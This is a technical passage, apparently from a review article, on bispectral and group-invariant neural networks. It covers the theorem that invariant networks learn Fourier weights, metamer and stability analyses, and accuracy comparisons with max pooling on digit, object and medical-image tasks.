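Because the output is invariant, shifting a neuron's weights leaves the function unchanged. By the third assumption, the shifted weights must then equal the original weights times some number u(g) of absolute value one. Shifting by g and then by h is the same as shifting by gh, so u(gh) = u(g)u(h), which is the defining rule of an irrep.

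On a ring of three points, let the weights be (a, b, c). Shifting them gives (c, a, b), which must equal u times (a, b, c) for some number u. So c = ua, a = ub and b = uc, and combining these gives u³ = 1. Then u is one of the three cube roots of 1, which are 1, w and w². Up to a constant, the weights are therefore (1, 1, 1), (1, w, w²) or (1, w², w), which are the three rows of the Fourier transform.

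This doesn't prevent every neuron from learning the same wave. If the rows of W are also orthogonal and of equal length, each irrep must appear exactly once, and W is the whole Fourier transform up to constants. The reconstruction term in Sanborn and colleagues' training loss pushes the rows towards being orthogonal and of equal length.

For a non-commutative group, each unit's weight at a group element can be a matrix. A unitary matrix replaces the number u(g), and the weights must span all matrices of their size, not just be nonzero. The same argument then shows that the unit's weights are a matrix-valued irrep multiplied by a fixed matrix.

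The proof treats signals as complex-valued, which matters for the power spectrum. Take the weights (1+i, 1−i, 1+i, 1−i) on a ring of four points. For real signals, |Wx|² is the square of the sum of the values plus the square of their alternating sum. Shifting the signal doesn't change this quantity, even though the weights mix two irreps. For complex signals, a shift can change |Wx|², so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. The cubic product of the bispectral network rules out these weights even for real signals, because its imaginary part changes sign when the signal shifts by one place.

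### Approximate invariance

No trained network is exactly invariant, so Marchetti and colleagues also prove a version that allows small deviations. If the network is close enough to invariant and W is close enough to orthogonal, the Cayley table recovered from the weights is exactly right.

The guarantee is possible because a multiplication table is discrete. In an exact Fourier matrix for a group of n elements, with entries of length one, the columns for any two different elements are √(2n) apart. For eight elements that distance is 4, so the product of the columns for g and h is still closest to the column for gh if it is less than 2 away from it.

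If W is perfectly orthogonal, the theorem requires each neuron's shifted weights to be within

0.71 / (√n + 1)

of the original weights times a number of length one. For eight elements this allows an error of about 6.5% of the length of the weights. For 256 elements, the size of the group of shifts of a 16×16 image, it allows only about 0.26%. The table may well survive larger errors, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. But the guarantee becomes very demanding at the size of even a small image.

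### Which networks the theorem covers

Bispectral networks and the related power-spectrum networks satisfy the assumption about unitary symmetries. A single layer of ordinary neurons with complex weights also satisfies it for many activation functions, such as a sigmoid applied to the absolute value of Wx.

For conventional deep networks, Marchetti and colleagues say that the property holds only "to an extent". The first layer must have complex, mutually orthogonal weights and a smooth activation function, and near a zero input, the later layers must act like a weighted sum with distinct nonzero weights. Even then, the result covers only the first layer. Practical networks almost always use real weights, and it is an open question whether the framework covers attention, the central operation of language models.

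The theorem also assumes one input value per group element. For an image made of several orbits of pixels, such as concentric rings, Marchetti and colleagues can apply the argument to each ring separately. This would explain why the rotation network's filters are waves around the disk, but not why they vary from centre to rim as disk harmonics do. It also doesn't cover a pixel at the exact centre, which rotation doesn't move.

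Neel Nanda and colleagues found Fourier features in networks trained on modular arithmetic, and Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found them in networks that learn to compose group elements. Marchetti and colleagues cite both results, but the link to the theorem is suggestive and indirect. In modular addition, changing one input changes the correct answer, so the network must not be invariant to that change. The task has a hidden invariance, since adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the sum the same, but the input is a pair of numbers instead of a signal on the group.

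The theorem gives the weights that a network must have once it is invariant, but it does not show that gradient descent will reach them. *Sequential Group Composition* addresses that question with its result that networks learn one irrep at a time, though only for composition tasks.

The theorem is useful for interpretability mainly because it makes a falsifiable prediction. Someone who knows the group can list the possible weights before training, and a network of the right kind with different weights can't be exactly invariant. This is a much firmer basis for interpreting weights than noticing that a filter looks like a wave. But the theorem requires an exact symmetry and a known task, and a model trained on ordinary photographs has neither. Objects go out of frame, and the task may depend on which way up they are.

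Early layers of image networks tend to learn filters that respond to short stretches of wave confined to one part of the image, as cells in the visual cortex do. Shifting a confined wave moves it to a new place, so the result is not the original times a number, and the proof fails at its second step. Marchetti and colleagues suspect that groupoids, structures in which only some pairs of transformations can be composed, could extend the theory to these filters, but they leave this to future work.

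## Tests of robustness and accuracy

The robustness claims for bispectral networks concern attacks that change an image beyond recognition without changing the classifier's answer. The better-known kind of attack changes the answer by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice.

Sanborn and Miolane argue that an attacker can exploit max pooling by designing an unrelated image with the same maxima as the original, so that the network gives both the same label. If a complete invariant replaces the maximum, no such image should exist.

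A complete pooling layer doesn't guarantee a complete network, because the layer acts on the filters' responses, which may already have lost part of the image. One of the rotation networks that Mataigne and colleagues trained applies 24 filters at eight angles, which gives 192 responses. A standard 28×28 digit has 784 pixels. Since each response is a weighted sum of pixels, there are at least 592 independent ways to change the digit without changing any response, and no pooling layer can detect these changes.

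### The metamer test

A metamer is an input that a model represents the same way as a target, even though the two are not in the same orbit. To look for metamers, Sanborn and colleagues start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its representation nearly matches that of a target digit. They then check whether the resulting image is a rotated copy of the target.

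They ran this search on the bispectral network trained on rotated image patches and on two networks trained to classify rotated digits, E2CNN and Augerino. E2CNN is a G-CNN with rotations built in, while Augerino learns how wide a range of rotations, shifts and similar transformations to allow. Every search on the bispectral network ended at a rotated copy of the target. On the other two networks, many searches ended in noise or unrelated shapes that the network still represented and classified like the target. By the paper's rough estimate, 35% of Augerino's images looked something like their targets.

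The comparison is uneven because Sanborn and colleagues matched different stages of the networks. For the bispectral network, they matched the output of the triple products, before the separate classifier. For the other two, they matched the layer just before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into class probabilities. By that layer, a good classifier has discarded most of what distinguishes one handwritten 7 from another.

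The full bispectral classifier would fail the same test at the same depth. It compresses the bispectral output to 500 complex numbers, then passes them through layers of 128, 128, 64 and 32 units. An input has 256 pixels, and rotation accounts for only one degree of freedom, so 32 numbers can't distinguish all the orbits. The full classifier must therefore have metamers, which the published search missed because it stopped too early in the network.

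Sanborn and Miolane ran a fairer version of the test. They trained pairs of networks with the same basic design, one with max pooling and one with the triple correlation, then searched for inputs that matched a target's representation just before the classifier. For 100 random target digits, every search on the triple-correlation network ended in the target's orbit, while the max-pooling network had metamers for every target. The two representations still differ greatly in size. With eight rotations, the triple correlation gives 36 numbers per filter and max pooling gives one. Mataigne and colleagues ran a smaller check on the selective bispectrum itself, with three signals of 30 points, and recovered all three up to a shift.

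These searches can't prove that no metamers exist, and a near match may be enough for an attacker. In the reconstruction test by Mathe and colleagues, gradient descent matched the invariants to within 1% for 14 of the 16 spherical digits but recovered only nine of the digits. So at least five searches ended at an image that was not a rotation of the target but had almost the same invariants. These images are not exact metamers, but a 1% difference could easily be too small to change a classifier's output.

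### Different signals with similar outputs

Completeness guarantees that different orbits get different outputs, but not how different. To measure this, mathematicians compare the distance between two outputs with the distance between the orbits, which is

d(x, y) = min ‖x − gy‖, over all g in the group.

An invariant φ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants α and β such that, for all signals x and y,

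α d(x, y) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ β d(x, y).

The upper bound prevents small changes in the signal from causing large changes in the output, and the lower bound prevents signals that are far apart from getting nearly equal outputs.

Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023), in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, prove that no polynomial invariant satisfies the lower bound. This rules out the bispectrum, which is a polynomial. For example, on a ring of three points, the orbits of the flat signal (1, 1, 1) and the signal (1, 1+ε, 1−ε) are √2 ε apart, because shifting the flat signal doesn't change it. Both signals have F(0) = 3, but |F(1)|² is 0 for the first and 3ε² for the second, so the largest change in any bispectral coefficient is 9ε².

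| ε | Distance between the orbits | Largest change in a coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.0009 |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.000009 |

Every tenfold reduction in the distance reduces the change in the output a hundredfold, so no constant α can work.

Because the bispectrum is smooth, adding (0, ε, −ε) to the flat signal doesn't change the output to first order. Adding either of the perturbation's shifts has the same effect on the output. The three versions sum to zero, so their first-order effects must also sum to zero, and since those effects are equal, each must be zero. The same happens at any signal that some transformation leaves unchanged. Dividing the output by its length, as Sanborn and colleagues do, doesn't help, because shifts still leave the flat signal unchanged.

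The objection is weaker for signals whose Fourier coefficients are all well away from zero. Near each such signal, inverting the bispectrum magnifies errors by at most a fixed factor, but Cahill and colleagues show that no single factor works for all these signals. Lantow and Miolane encountered a practical form of this problem, in which small divisors amplify noise during inversion.

Polynomial invariants of three-dimensional rotations behave similarly. According to *Invariant Shape Analysis of Surfaces with Spherical Topology* (2026), they satisfy an upper bound if the signals are bounded in size. But near unusually symmetric signals, the distance between orbits can be proportional to the square root of the difference in the invariants. A difference of 0.0001 in the invariants could then correspond to a distance of around 0.01.

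As a partial remedy, Cahill and colleagues also show that a finite group has a bi-Lipschitz polynomial invariant on signals of a fixed norm if every transformation except the identity changes every such signal. On a ring with a prime number of points, subtracting each signal's mean meets this condition. But for a ring of n points, their construction uses products of up to n Fourier coefficients, while the bispectrum needs only three.

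Among researchers who work on the bispectrum, Mathe and colleagues come closest to a reply. They acknowledge that the numerical conditioning of their spherical invariant at high levels of detail is an open problem.

The metamer test doesn't cover the better-known kind of attack, in which a small perturbation changes the label. The upper bound gives some protection, since the bispectrum of an image with limited brightness can't jump when the image changes slightly. But the classifier that takes the bispectrum as input can still magnify small differences. There may also be a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, because a complete invariant preserves every detail of the image, including details that max pooling would have discarded and that an attacker can alter. Neither of the 2023 papers measures robustness to small perturbations, so it's unclear whether bispectral networks are more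 or less vulnerable to them than other networks.

### Max pooling with enough filters

The case against max pooling also depends on the number of filters. In *Group-invariant max filtering*, Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2022) study the same operation and prove that for a finite group acting on signals of d numbers, 2d generic filters distinguish every pair of orbits. A 16×16 image would need 512 filters to meet this bound.

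The proof works by counting dimensions. A filter can fail to separate x from y only if it is orthogonal to the difference between x and some transformed copy of y. Each filter that fails therefore imposes one condition on the pair of signals, which has only 2d adjustable numbers. The guarantee covers all signals, including those with zero Fourier coefficients, which the bispectrum's theorem excludes.

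Max filtering is also stable. Cahill, Iverson and colleagues state in *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (2026) that 2d generic max filters are bi-Lipschitz. The maximum has sharp corners where the best-matching position switches, so the argument about smooth invariants doesn't apply. For three families of groups, including finite groups of rotations in the plane, they also prove that max filters followed by a suitable linear layer bring the ratio β/α arbitrarily close to its smallest possible value.

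None of this helps max pooling in the networks Miolane's group tested, which have far fewer filters than pixels. Training also may not produce generic filters. For example, if the filters on a ring are all cosine waves, their maxima give only the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients, and adding more waves never recovers the phases.

### Accuracy in 2023 and 2024

Sanborn and colleagues tested their network on rotated handwritten digits, shrunk to 16×16 pixels. They kept the weights learned from 100 natural image patches and trained only the classifier on digits. The network reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for Augerino and 99.3% for E2CNN. It made nearly three times as many errors as E2CNN, but E2CNN's designers had supplied the group. The only other model in the comparison that learned its group scored about 97%, and a linear classifier without invariance scored 54.7%.

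Sanborn and Miolane compared their triple-correlation layer with max pooling over four training runs, using small networks with one convolutional layer and roughly equal numbers of parameters. On digits, the new layer raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.5% under rotations, and from 92.2% to 93.1% when they added reflections. On three-dimensional models of furniture and other household objects, it raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the 24 rotations of a cube and by 3.5 points when they included reflections.

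The layer computes T(a, b) for every pair of group elements. Since T(a, b) = T(b, a), a group of n elements requires n(n+1)/2 outputs per filter, which is 36 for eight rotations but 1,176 for the 48 symmetries of a cube. Each output is a sum over the whole group, so the number of operations grows as n³. With the selective bispectrum, the number of outputs grows only in proportion to n.

Mataigne and colleagues compared all three layers on rotated or reflected digits and letters, again in small networks with similar numbers of parameters:

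| Task | Filters | Max pooling | Selective bispectrum | Triple correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotations | 24 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Digits, rotations and reflections | 4 | 78% | 93% | 96% |
| Letters, rotations | 24 | 76% | 77% | 80% |
| Letters, rotations and reflections | 20 | 71% | 74% | 79% |

With only two filters, max pooling's accuracy on digits fell below 60%, while both complete layers stayed above 85%. Max pooling caught up as the number of filters grew. Mataigne and colleagues explain that if the maximum can take N+1 values, K filters allow up to (N+1)^K combinations, which is soon more than enough to separate ten digits.

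The triple correlation also beat the selective bispectrum in every row, although both are complete for generic signals. Mataigne and colleagues suspect that the triple correlation's redundant coefficients make the information easier for a small classifier to use. If so, completeness alone is a poor guide to accuracy, because a small classifier's accuracy also depends on how the information is represented.

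### The 2026 library

The software library by Mathe and colleagues makes the selective bispectrum cheap enough for larger tests. The table gives the number of coefficients per signal and the time to process a batch of 16 signals on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor:

| Transformations | Selective coefficients | Full coefficients | Selective time | Full time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of a 128-point ring | 128 | 8,256 | 0.14 ms | 8.81 ms |
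| Shifts of a 32×32 image | 1,024 | 524,800 | 0.08 ms | 0.31 ms |
| Rotations of a sphere, to degree 16 | 426 | 1,341 | 0.63 ms | 53.61 ms |

The module for rotations of a cube takes 0.68 ms. On ordinary processors, the sphere module is much slower, taking 2 to 45 ms depending on the machine, while the others still take less than a millisecond. Max pooling is far more compact, producing one number per filter compared with 172 for the cube's selective bispectrum.

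Mathe and colleagues tested the bispectrum layer in G-CNNs on two medical datasets. They trained the networks on images in their original orientation and tested them on rotated copies. In 46 comparisons with other pooling methods and with ordinary networks trained on rotated examples, the bispectrum was never significantly worse.

The first dataset contains 327,680 patches of lymph-node tissue, which the network must classify by whether they show cancer. All methods performed about equally. However, with three training runs per method, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.025 or more in AUC, a score on which guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best competing method scored 0.016 higher on the full dataset, a difference the test could easily have missed even if it was real.

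The second dataset consists of three-dimensional scans of abdominal organs, with 971 training examples and 11 classes. The bispectrum reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for max pooling in the same small network. The small bispectrum network, with 0.46 million parameters, also beat the largest max-pooling network, with 6 million, by 2.6 points. The bispectrum's advantage disappeared with 250 or fewer training examples. In the largest networks it shrank to 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

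The gain on organs also depends on the order of two steps after the pooling. Mathe and colleagues put a learned linear layer before the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the ReLU comes first, it removes every negative coefficient before the linear layer can use it. In a separate set of three runs, that order reduced the bispectrum's accuracy to 73.6% in the small network and 73.9% in the large one, compared with 73.1% and 76.0% for max pooling. Mathe and colleagues tried four versions for the bispectrum and only one for each rival. They chose among the four using validation data rather than test data, but some of the five-point gain may still come from the extra tuning.

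Neither network is close to the best published results on organs. Other rotation-equivariant networks of similar or smaller size reach 86.6% to 87.9%. Mathe and colleagues acknowledge that their own absolute accuracy "is not competitive", and they used a plain network to isolate the effect of the pooling layer.

The clearest evidence that phase matters comes from tests on handwritten digits projected onto a sphere. A small classifier using the selective spherical bispectrum scored 95.8% on digits in new orientations, while one using the power spectrum scored 77.7%. Enlarging the power-spectrum classifier to 550,000 parameters raised its accuracy only to 80.1%, while a bispectral classifier with 25,000 parameters reached 94.1%. So the power-spectrum classifier is less accurate because of the information that the power spectrum discards. The accuracy of an ordinary flat-image network fell from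 99.1% to 13.4% when the test digits were rotated.

This comparison included two networks that learn rotation-equivariant features, but not max pooling. A spherical convolutional network scored 96.1%, not significantly different from the bispectrum, and took four times as long to run. A network built from tensor products scored about a quarter of a percentage point higher than the bispectrum but took 364 times as long.

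The spherical convolutional network outperformed the bispectrum by 13 points with 100 training examples and by 1.3 points with 12,500, so Mathe and colleagues recommend a learned spherical network when examples are scarce. They also advise against the bispectrum when the relevant symmetry is unknown or involves several groups, because each module in the library is invariant to one specific group. In those cases, they suggest training on transformed copies of the data or using a network with more flexible symmetry.
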